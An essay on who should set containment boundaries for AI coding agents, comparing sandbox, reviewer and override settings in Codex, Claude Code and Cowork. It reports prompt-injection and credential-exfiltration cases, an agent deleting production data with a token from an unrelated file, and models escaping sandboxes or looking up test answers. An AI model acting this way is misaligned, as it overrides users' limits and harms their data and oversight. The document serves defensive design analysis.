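# Who should set the containment boundary for AI agents: the vendor or the user

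## What a containment boundary is and who can set one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and send requests to other computers on someone's behalf. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use when accomplishing a task". Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it has finished or needs to ask something.

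A containment boundary is the technical limit on what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. The company that sells the agent can set this limit, but so can others. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. One firm can build the harness and another the model inside it, so the company selling the agent may control only part of it.

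### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a reported bug in a repository, the folder that holds a program's source code and its history. The bug makes a function return the wrong date on the last day of the month.

The agent starts by reading the report, the function and its tests, which requires read access to one folder. But a program running under the developer's account can ordinarily read whatever the developer can, including private keys, saved passwords and the folders of unrelated projects.

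To reproduce the fault, the agent installs the program's dependencies. It downloads other people's code from a public registry and runs the installation scripts. Coding agents routinely execute code that no human has reviewed, according to *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a tool for confining such code. From this step on, the boundary has to contain other people's code as well as the model's own commands. The agent then runs the tests, which are also programs and may write files or connect to a database. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the package managers and test runners that the agent starts inherit its limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

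Last, the agent pushes the corrected code to a shared server. It needs the network again, and this time it also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the requester's identity to a service. A push can trigger an automatic deployment, which takes the work beyond the developer's machine. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its code editor Visual Studio Code, warns that stopping the agent does not reverse deployments or network requests that have already gone through.

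*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts steps like these into three tiers: reading only; editing, testing and temporary installation inside an isolated workspace; and full access, including the network, credentials, deployment and destructive file operations. The tiers are useful, but the bug fix does not fit neatly into them. Installing a package is a middle-tier step that usually needs the network, which is in the top tier, so somebody has to decide what limited network access to allow.

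Here, a containment boundary limits the files, network destinations and credentials available to an agent. A file limit lists the folders the agent can read or write. A network limit usually lists the addresses it can contact, but such a list permits more than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a leak through Anthropic's own address, which had to stay open. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic's engineers now treat approving an address as allowing every function that anyone can reach there.

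A credential extends an agent's containment boundary to wherever the credential is valid. In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, was running the coding tool Cursor with a Claude model. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, found a Railway token in an unrelated file, and used it. This also deleted production data, and the whole incident took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave access to the entire Railway account. Railway later recovered the data, according to its own report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Any one of three limits would have prevented the deletion: a token the agent could not read, a Railway address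 it could not contact, or a token valid only in the test environment.

The usual way to enforce limits on file and network access is a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts what a program can access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandboxed component should have no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them, and that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. That condition often fails. In Visual Studio Code, an agent can be only partly sandboxed even when the sandbox is on, because the sandbox covers terminal commands and the processes they start but not the editor's built-in file tools, which have separate permission checks.

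### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's engineers name three sources of harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. Misuse includes both malice and carelessness, such as telling the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command the user does not understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. The engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. They add that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Outside attackers work through the files, tools and connections that the agent uses.

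Prompt injection is an attack peculiar to language models in which someone puts text where an agent will read it, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In the bug fix, the bug report or a package's documentation could contain such text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the flaw has no clean fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone uses a web form to insert commands into a database query. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep instructions and data separate. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it separates a recruiter's instruction to score a CV from a hidden sentence in the CV that orders the model to approve the candidate.

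David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should rely more on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would make agents less useful, because an agent that had read a stranger's bug report could no longer push code.

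Who is better placed to set the boundary depends on the source of harm. If the user is careless, a boundary that the user can remove at will gives little protection. The vendor arguably knows most about model misbehaviour, since it can learn from failures across many customers. But a company knows better than the vendor which of its own assets an attacker would want to steal.

### Containment, supervision and training

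Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do within its boundary. An agent that can only read a database might leak the contents, but the same model with write access can also destroy them.

Containment caps the blast radius. Training works on the likelihood. On a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 held the attackers' success to roughly 0.1% on single attempts, and to 5–6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to its responses. Those are low rates, and an attacker who can keep trying gets the higher one. Written instructions to a model are in the same position as training. Visual Studio Code's documentation is blunt about it: "Instructions guide behavior, but aren't enforcement." Cursor's rules forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, heise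 online reports, and the PocketOS agent deleted the volume anyway. (The deletion was not a Git command, so the rule arguably did not even reach it. A narrower token would not have depended on anyone's wording.)

Supervision means that a person or a program judges individual actions. A permission prompt stops the agent and asks the user to approve an action, while an automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Approval rules determine whether an action can run without asking, and a sandbox limits what the action can touch once it runs. Supervisors make mistakes, so supervision also only makes unwanted actions less likely and can't rule them out. Users tire of prompts, and the automated reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, misses about 17% of the actions that overstep the agent's task. OpenAI's reviewer does not examine routine actions that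 the sandbox already allows, so whoever sets the sandbox's boundary also determines how many actions are reviewed.

An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 showed how these layers differ. A researcher tricked an employee by email into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reports that the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. One prompt is not enough to estimate how often people fall for such emails. But the instruction came from the real user, so a model trained to respect the user's intent had nothing suspicious to detect. A limit on outgoing traffic, or on reading the credentials file, would have worked no matter who gave the instruction.

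Containment also has drawbacks. When Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, it can do very little damage, but it also cannot work on the user's own files. The virtual machine around Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, kept out the security software that corporate customers use to monitor their computers. Whether a limit is worth its drawbacks depends on risk tolerance, meaning how much expected loss someone accepts in return for what the agent can do. Who sets the boundary matters mainly because people differ in their risk tolerance.

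### The parties, and three questions in one

The PocketOS case involved nearly all the relevant parties. Cursor's maker was the vendor, the company that supplies the agent product, and Anthropic had made the model. PocketOS was the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, and whoever there gave the agent its task was the user. Railway was the service owner, which runs a system that the agent uses. The car-rental companies had a contract with PocketOS, but a motorist with a lost booking would have been an outside party, someone the agent's actions affect who has no agreement with its vendor or its user.

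They cannot all set the same limits, and the outside party cannot set any. A company that only hosts the model is poorly placed to limit which files an agent can reach. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their operators, assumes that the host logs requests to the model but cannot see the agent's software and tools, which run on the operator's machines. Anthropic had a similar problem when it fixed the leak through its own address. Its servers could not tell a request by Cowork from any other customer's, so its engineers put the new filter on the user's computer, inside the virtual machine. A service owner can limit what each token permits and make destructive actions reversible, as Railway did afterwards by holding every deletion made through its API for 48 hours.

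The choice between vendor and user therefore involves three questions: who picks the default (the setting in force until someone changes it), who may change it, and who bears the losses when the boundary fails.

Vendors have picked very different defaults. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found a built-in sandbox in Codex, an optional one in Claude Code and none in OpenCode. Users can change a default, but the vendor's choice stands for those who don't know about it. Railway offered narrower tokens than the one PocketOS stored, so on paper the customer chose the broader access. But PocketOS's chief executive says the screen for creating tokens gave no warning of how much the token could do, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

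Permission to change the setting can belong to the user, an administrator or nobody, and it can depend on conditions. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account on an online platform. They argue that if the platform decides, it can shut out agents at its discretion, and users and agent makers invest too little in the technology. If the user decides, the platform and other people bear some of the costs. They propose certifying agents that meet verifiable standards for security, logging and revocable permission. Certified agents would get protected access, and the platform could refuse the rest.

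Who pays for the damage an agent does has little to do with who clicked to allow it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, includes a sample notice for employees. An earlier version of the notice told them that they remained responsible for any action an agent took on their machine. The paper dropped that line because it could be wrong in some legal systems. French law caps what an employee can owe the firm for a mistake, and makes the firm liable to outsiders for what its staff do. An employee there could set a bad boundary and leave the firm to pay most of the bill. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who made the decision.

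### The freelancer on the client's server

A freelance developer might instead do the bug fix for a small company, logging in to its server with credentials the company issued and running her own agent there. The vendor's prompts go to her, and she can widen the boundary when it slows her down. But the files belong to the company, the customer records belong in a sense to its customers, and the company may not know that an agent is involved. Collins (2026) reported a similar case in October, in *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*, in which an Accenture contractor connected an agent to a secure Pentagon network and afterwards sent data to a website described as high-risk.

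If "the user" means the person who gives the agent its tasks, the freelancer is the user. American case law gives this reading some support. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that acts inside shoppers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a district court provisionally sided with Amazon, finding Perplexity's access unauthorised whether or not the shoppers had agreed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). In August the appeals court reversed, holding that under the federal anti-hacking statute the agent is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026) and that the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon's servers. By analogy, the freelancer accessed the client's server and the agent was her tool.

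However, the analogy is weak on the most important point, because the shoppers were using their own accounts and she is using someone else's. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, also stresses that the court expressly declined to extend its reasoning to other facts. Zhang and Xu give the right to appoint an automated proxy to the account holder, who is more plausibly the client when the account is on the client's server. Under their definition, she would need the client's consent to use the agent as well as its consent to her own access.

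Much then depends on whether the agent has its own identity or inherits its user's permissions, a question Anthropic leaves open. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, advises developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys. If the agent had its own key, the client could give it less access than the freelancer has, revoke that access separately, and find the agent's actions in the logs. If the agent uses her login, the client's server cannot distinguish the two, and any limit the client sets on the agent also applies to her.

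The vendor picked the default boundary and the freelancer can change it, but the client bears any loss first and can then make whatever claim against the freelancer their contract allows. The boundary protects the client's data but reflects the freelancer's risk tolerance. The client could still narrow the access its credential gives, provided someone tells the client that an agent will be using it.

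## Defaults, fixed limits and overrides: how today's products divide the decision

Most agent products let several people set the containment boundary, each within limits set by someone with more authority. A default is a setting that applies until someone changes it. An override is a setting or command that a person uses to widen or remove the boundary. A managed setting is a rule that a deployer's administrator imposes on all its users. A fixed limit is a restriction that people with less authority than whoever set it cannot remove.

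"Below" refers to a ranking with the vendor at the top, then the administrator, the user and the agent. A limit that an administrator fixes binds the user but not the administrator. The terms overlap, because an administrator can use a managed setting either to give employees a starting point or to take away a choice.

The same restriction can fall under any of these terms. In a new installation of OpenAI's Codex, the commands that the agent runs have no network access by default, but the user can override this with one line in a settings file. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two further options for a company's administrator. The administrator can put the restriction in a file of managed defaults, in which case employees can turn on network access during a session, but Codex restores the restriction the next time it starts. Or the administrator can fix a list of permitted addresses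 that employees cannot extend.

### Codex: a sandbox by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers two separate choices, the sandbox mode and the approval policy. By default on a user's own machine, commands can write only to the current folder and temporary folders and cannot use the network, and Codex must ask before going beyond either limit. OpenAI recommends this default for version-controlled folders and read-only access for other folders, presumably because edits are harder to undo without version control.

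Under the default, the agent in the bug fix can read the code, correct the function and run the tests without asking for approval. Installing dependencies requires network access, so Codex asks for approval first. Committing the change also requires approval, because Git stores the project's history in a folder that the sandbox keeps read-only. Pushing the commit requires approval too, because it uses the network.

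The default is looser about reading, so someone who wants to keep a folder of private keys unreadable has to add a rule. "Network off" applies to commands but not to Codex's separate web search tool, which by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI prefers the index because it exposes the agent to less prompt injection than live pages would, but it still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

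OpenAI tells users to configure Codex's sandbox and approval settings "based on your risk tolerance". Users can add writable folders, allow network access to particular addresses or turn on full network access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes this as running commands "with limits you control". Users can also remove both the sandbox and the approvals with the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` or its alias, `--yolo`.

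OpenAI marks the flag as not recommended, but gives a legitimate use for it. Codex's sandbox sometimes cannot start inside a container, an isolated environment that the user has set up separately. The user can then use the flag to run Codex without the sandbox and rely on the container to confine it. On a laptop without a container, the same flag removes the boundary. OpenAI warns that even inside a container, a malicious project could steal whatever the container holds, including the user's Codex credentials.

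### What an administrator can forbid

Codex administrators have a second file for requirements that employees cannot override. They can forbid `--yolo` with two lines in this file, one listing the approval policies employees may choose and the other listing the sandbox modes, as long as both omit the options that the flag selects. If an employee uses the flag anyway, Codex falls back to a permitted setting and notifies the employee. The ban also supports other limits, because a list of permitted addresses does little to restrict a command that runs outside the sandbox.

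Command rules in this file can only tighten the boundary, by requiring a prompt or forbidding a command. If rules conflict, the most restrictive one applies. An administrator can also set different limits for different machines, such as read-only access on laptops and write access on dedicated development servers.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer scheme, still in beta, in which users choose among named profiles that combine file and network rules. Once an administrator lists the permitted profiles, Codex refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. This protects the company from the vendor's changes as well as its own staff's choices, because a software update cannot make a broader profile available before someone at the company has considered it.

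For compatibility with older versions, OpenAI's Codex treats two settings in the managed defaults file, the sandbox mode and the approval policy, as requirements rather than defaults. An administrator who means only to suggest a starting value for either may therefore impose it.

Whether these limits apply also depends on how they reach the machine. If an administrator has OpenAI's servers deliver the requirements, Codex runs without them when it has no valid stored copy and cannot fetch a new one. Installing the requirements file on each machine prevents this, though an employee with administrator rights on the laptop could presumably edit it. On Windows, a ban on reading certain files covers Codex's own file tools but not the programs it starts from a shell.

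OpenAI (2026) has published the settings it uses for its own staff, and they are stricter than the ones it gives the public. Employees must keep the sandbox on. Codex can contact a list of expected addresses, must ask about unfamiliar ones, and cannot contact the text-sharing site Pastebin. As a deployer, OpenAI has fixed a limit that it leaves to each customer as a vendor. That is consistent if one thinks a company knows its own risks best, but it also shows that OpenAI did not want all its employees to be able to turn the sandbox off.

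Approval requests in Codex go to the user by default. A user can send them to an automated reviewer instead, and an administrator can require this. If the reviewer denies an action, the user can tell it to go ahead. But according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer treats that instruction as context and can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Claude Code: a reviewer by default

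In Claude Code, by contrast, the automated reviewer is on by default and the sandbox is optional. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode, in which it asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, which turns on the reviewer. It justified the change with tests in which auto mode did at least as well as manual review.

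With version 2.1.283, Anthropic extended the auto mode default to interactive sessions on every plan, in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code. Users who had saved a different choice keep it. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, so Anthropic does not apply one default to every customer. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode, where an action that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged for its approval in advance.

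A user who also wants a sandbox types `/sandbox`. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that commands can then write only to the working folder and contact only approved addresses, though they can still read nearly the whole computer. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless a setting has been changed to make this an error. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again outside it, and no prompt is needed if a rule already allows the command. A stricter setting prevents these retries.

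A reviewer supervises the agent rather than containing it, so a new Claude Code user has no containment boundary beyond the limits of their own computer account until they turn on the sandbox. Codex, by contrast, gives new users a boundary from the start, and a human, usually the user, decides when the agent may cross it.

### How the reviewer decides

Claude Code passes each action through a fixed order of checks. It first applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written to allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows reads and most edits inside the working folder, and asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file elsewhere. Nearly everything else, mostly shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of the rule, and can look for another way to do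 the task.

The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. When Claude Code itself sends it an action, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not see the files, web pages or command output that the agent has read, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach it directly. But this also means that if the agent gets a folder's name only from a command's output and then tries to delete the folder through a variable, the reviewer cannot determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the path.

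At the start of a session, the reviewer treats the working folder and the project's configured servers as trusted and everything else as external. Its built-in rules are long, but most of them address a few dangers:

| Danger | Examples that the reviewer blocks by default |
|---|---|
| Data leaving | Sending sensitive data to outside addresses; pushing secrets to a public repository |
| Destruction | Overwriting a shared branch's history; deleting files that existed before the session; mass deletion in cloud storage |
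| Effects on shared systems | Deploying to production; granting access rights; changing shared infrastructure |
| Weaker oversight | Disabling automated checks; deleting a security test; starting another agent without a sandbox or approvals |

By default, it lets the agent install dependencies the project already lists, make read-only web requests, and push to most branches of the project's own repository. The agent can also read credentials from the project's `.env` file and send them to the service they belong to.

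Under these rules the agent could finish the whole bug fix without prompting the user, while Codex would have asked at the installation, the commit and the push. This can be a problem at companies that deploy automatically from their main branch, because the reviewer blocks production deployments but permits an ordinary push to main, which triggers one. The reviewer does check pushes for secrets and judges pushes to branches with names like `production` separately, but it can't account for every company's release process. A company can describe its process to the reviewer or add a rule that requires a prompt before each push.

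Claude Code's reviewer blocks the deletion of a lasting resource, such as a storage volume, if the agent did not create it and the user did not name it. As written, this rule would have covered the deletion at PocketOS, but PocketOS was using Cursor, so the reviewer was not involved.

Users can add limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until that person lifts the restriction. However, Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule. The reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must persist.

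### Which user rules the reviewer sets aside

Before auto mode existed, many users avoided prompts by writing rules that allow a whole class of commands, such as any shell command or anything that starts with `python`. The `python` rule is also broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. If these rules stayed in force, the commands they allow would never reach the reviewer, so Claude Code suspends the rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it.

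Narrow rules stay in force, such as one that allows `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. They too can leave gaps, because a permitted command may accept an argument that makes it destructive. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every rule allowing a shell command and sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, which slows the agent somewhat.

Because of the suspension, switching to auto mode can reduce what an agent does unchecked. If a user had allowed every command, the vendor's model now checks those commands. The user still has the choice, since one key press returns to Manual mode and restores the old rules.

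### How hard a hard denial is

The reviewer's blocking rules come in two strengths. A written exception or a clear, specific instruction from the user overrides a soft denial. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history, and neither does "you can force-push", because it does not name the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

A hard denial always blocks the agent in auto mode. Anthropic includes one built-in rule of this kind, which prohibits sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

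The rule always applies inside the mode, but the user can leave the mode or replace the list of hard denials. Anyone who writes a new list without the marker `"$defaults"` removes the built-in rule, possibly without meaning to. By the definitions above, Anthropic's hard denial is a default with two overrides. The agent cannot argue its way past the denial, which also slows down a user who might otherwise approve a leak without thinking.

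An administrator can make some rules harder to escape, but has to pick the right kind. Employees cannot delete a company's entries from the reviewer's lists, yet they can add exceptions of their own, and an employee's exception can cancel a company's soft denial. Anthropic says outright that this is not a firm policy boundary. For commands that must never run, it points administrators to deny rules in the managed settings, which Claude Code applies before it consults the reviewer. Even these match a command as written, so a differently worded command with the same effect may get through. (Users can also install add-ons, called mods, that approve some calls a deny rule would block. Whether that extends to an administrator's deny rules is less clear.)

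If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session count. Neither users nor administrators can change these limits. In an unattended run there is usually nobody to ask, so the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with the rest of the task. OpenAI is stricter in Codex, where repeated denials stop the agent's run, partly to keep the agent from gaming the reviewer.

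The controls also behave differently when they fail. If Anthropic's servers are reviewing actions and return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default runs the command without it. Codex also denies an action when the reviewer fails, but starts without its cloud-delivered requirements when it cannot fetch them. An administrator who relies on either product's default behaviour may therefore have an agent running without the intended boundary.

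### Removing the checks altogether

Claude Code's nearest equivalent to `--yolo` is `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips the reviewer and nearly all prompts. Users have to enable it when they start Claude Code. The first time, they must accept responsibility in a dialogue for whatever the agent does unchecked. If they decline, Claude Code exits. An administrator can block the mode for everyone.

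For a time this mode still prompted the user before any recognised command that would delete the home folder, the working folder or another critical location. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* called that check a circuit breaker against model error. Version 2.1.311 then added an override for it, a variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, which Anthropic tells users to set only in an isolated environment whose contents they can accept losing. Anthropic gave way to users who run agents in disposable containers, where the check, though sensible on a laptop, protected nothing and held up the work.

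Both vendors are more careful about who can use an override. Claude Code reads that variable only from the environment in which someone starts the program, not from settings files. A project's own settings file also cannot switch on auto mode or `bypassPermissions`, or add exceptions for the reviewer. Otherwise a stranger could publish a repository that loosens the boundary for anyone who downloads it. Codex keeps its settings folder inside the workspace read-only, and Claude Code sends most of the agent's attempts to edit its own settings to the reviewer or the user. If an agent could freely rewrite its settings, it could in effect set its own boundary, and so could anyone who injected instructions into it.

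### Cowork and OpenClaw

Anthropic made a different choice for its office agent, Cowork. It did not expect the typical Cowork user to be able to judge a shell command, as many developers can. Its engineers concluded that when approving an exception takes expertise the user lacks, the boundary should be "absolute and always-on". They put the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. In the original design, the only parts of the real machine the agent could see were one folder chosen by the user and a folder of Claude settings. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

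The user still chooses which folder to share and whether to give the agent read-only access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion. The user can also connect the agent to online services. For corporate customers, an administrator can limit which folders anyone may share.

Anthropic has since moved some parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine, so "always-on" now accurately describes only the confinement of the code that the agent runs. The program that runs the agent is now outside, because Cowork used to be unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Local MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, also run outside. Some of them have to work with other software on the computer, such as a database, which they could not do from inside. A user who installs such a server gives the agent a route around the virtual machine, and Anthropic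 leaves it to administrators to decide which servers to permit.

Open-source agents such as OpenCode are at the opposite end, leaving confinement largely to whoever runs them. OpenClaw runs persistently, and its operator configures nearly everything. OpenAI runs agents of this kind internally and surrounds them with Codex's sandbox, automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, monitoring, and trusted control services. A company with a security team can assemble these protections, while someone running OpenClaw at home has the same freedom but must also supply the expertise.

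### Who owns the machine

The products divide the decision as follows. The last column covers limits that neither a user nor an administrator can remove.

| Product | Default | Who can widen it | What nobody outside the vendor can widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Sandbox on; writing limited to the workspace and temporary folders; no network for commands | The user, up to no limits at all, unless an administrator forbids it | Nothing |
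| Codex in the cloud | OpenAI's container; no internet while the agent works | The user, who can turn on internet access | The container |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Automated reviewer; no sandbox | The user, up to no checks at all, unless an administrator forbids it | No limit on reach; only the reviewer's thresholds of three and twenty blocks |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine around the code the agent runs; access to a chosen folder | The user, by sharing folders or adding services and tools, within an administrator's limits | The virtual machine around that code |

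The firmest limits are mostly on machines the vendor owns. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages and that have no access to the user's own computer. For installing software, it has a setup phase with network access and any necessary secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Claude Code's cloud sessions likewise do not offer `bypassPermissions`.

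A vendor has its own reasons to be strict when an agent runs on its servers. Anthropic's engineers write that when Claude runs code there, they are protecting both their own infrastructure and customers from one another. If one customer could remove the boundary, Anthropic and its other customers would bear much of the damage. On the user's own computer, most of the direct loss falls on the user, and the vendor has less control. It can decline to offer a way to turn the boundary off, but it cannot stop someone from choosing a different agent or modifying one whose source code is public, such as Codex.

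Cowork is the exception because it fixes a limit on a computer the vendor does not own. Anthropic justifies this limit by what the user can judge, but the same argument would apply equally to a developer who approves commands without reading them.

Managed settings also depend on ownership, because they apply only to the accounts and machines that the administrator's company manages. The freelancer's client could not use them to restrict her agent, even if it knew she was running one.

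## Can users judge the risk they accept?

On a user's own computer, Codex and Claude Code both let the user widen the containment boundary or remove it. The main argument for giving that decision to the vendor goes like this:

1. Agent products ask users to judge whether actions are safe.
2. Most users cannot judge them well, or do not try to.
3. The vendor's choice gives better results than the users' own choices.
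4. Whoever gets better results should make the choice.

If all four claims hold, the vendor should choose. The first is true of any product that relies on permission prompts. The last is as much about authority as about safety, and no experiment can settle it. Most of the evidence is about users' judgement and how it compares with the vendor's, and nearly all of that evidence concerns single commands.

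### One dangerous command among many

The largest direct test comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command, because only the text had changed.

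The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

One might hope to use both checks, with a person looking at whatever the reviewer lets through. In this experiment that would have stopped 6 more commands and raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers and reviewer had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They refused 6, so people tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer. (A user who saw only a few prompts might look harder at each one. The experiment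 did not test that.)

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts come to approve them without looking. Fatigue doesn't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

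### Would they have approved it on their own machines?

Anthropic ran this study and had a commercial interest in the result. Its agent can work for longer when users don't have to click to approve its actions, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users at corporate customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). This interest is a reason to want the study replicated, but not to assume its counts are wrong.

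A more serious problem is that Anthropic's testers were in a controlled environment with nothing of their own at stake. People who believe an environment is disposable have little reason to refuse an agent's requests in it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

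However, the testers knew that someone was assessing their work, which ought to have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger, and the refusal rate among people working on their own code could be well above 13.6%. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because they were equally low at the start and end of a session, but a paid task may bore people sooner than their own work does.

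Anthropic also has data from real use, which shows that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (earlier company posts put it at 93%). The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because attentive users would also approve most requests if most were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that they probably are. Anthropic contrasts this rate with how users respond to plans, the outlines of intended work that the agent submits before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans. They may do so only because they want a different approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they spotted a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that people read plans and compare them with what they wanted, and it is much less clear that they do this with commands.

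Anthropic then compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as severe as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

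These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 12 in each did serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 of the manual sessions and 500 of the auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Agents work for longer stretches in auto mode, which might well attract more flags. Flagging could also be biased the other way, which would make the true gap larger. In addition, users at that time had chosen auto mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they were doing. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion but adds little support for it.

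### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the experiment, so its mistakes on harmless actions matter as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reviewer's error rates on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
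| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The reviewer therefore rarely interferes. The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of what it misses, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without making the results worse overall. So the reviewer is weakest at judging whether the user wanted an action, which the user could answer at once.

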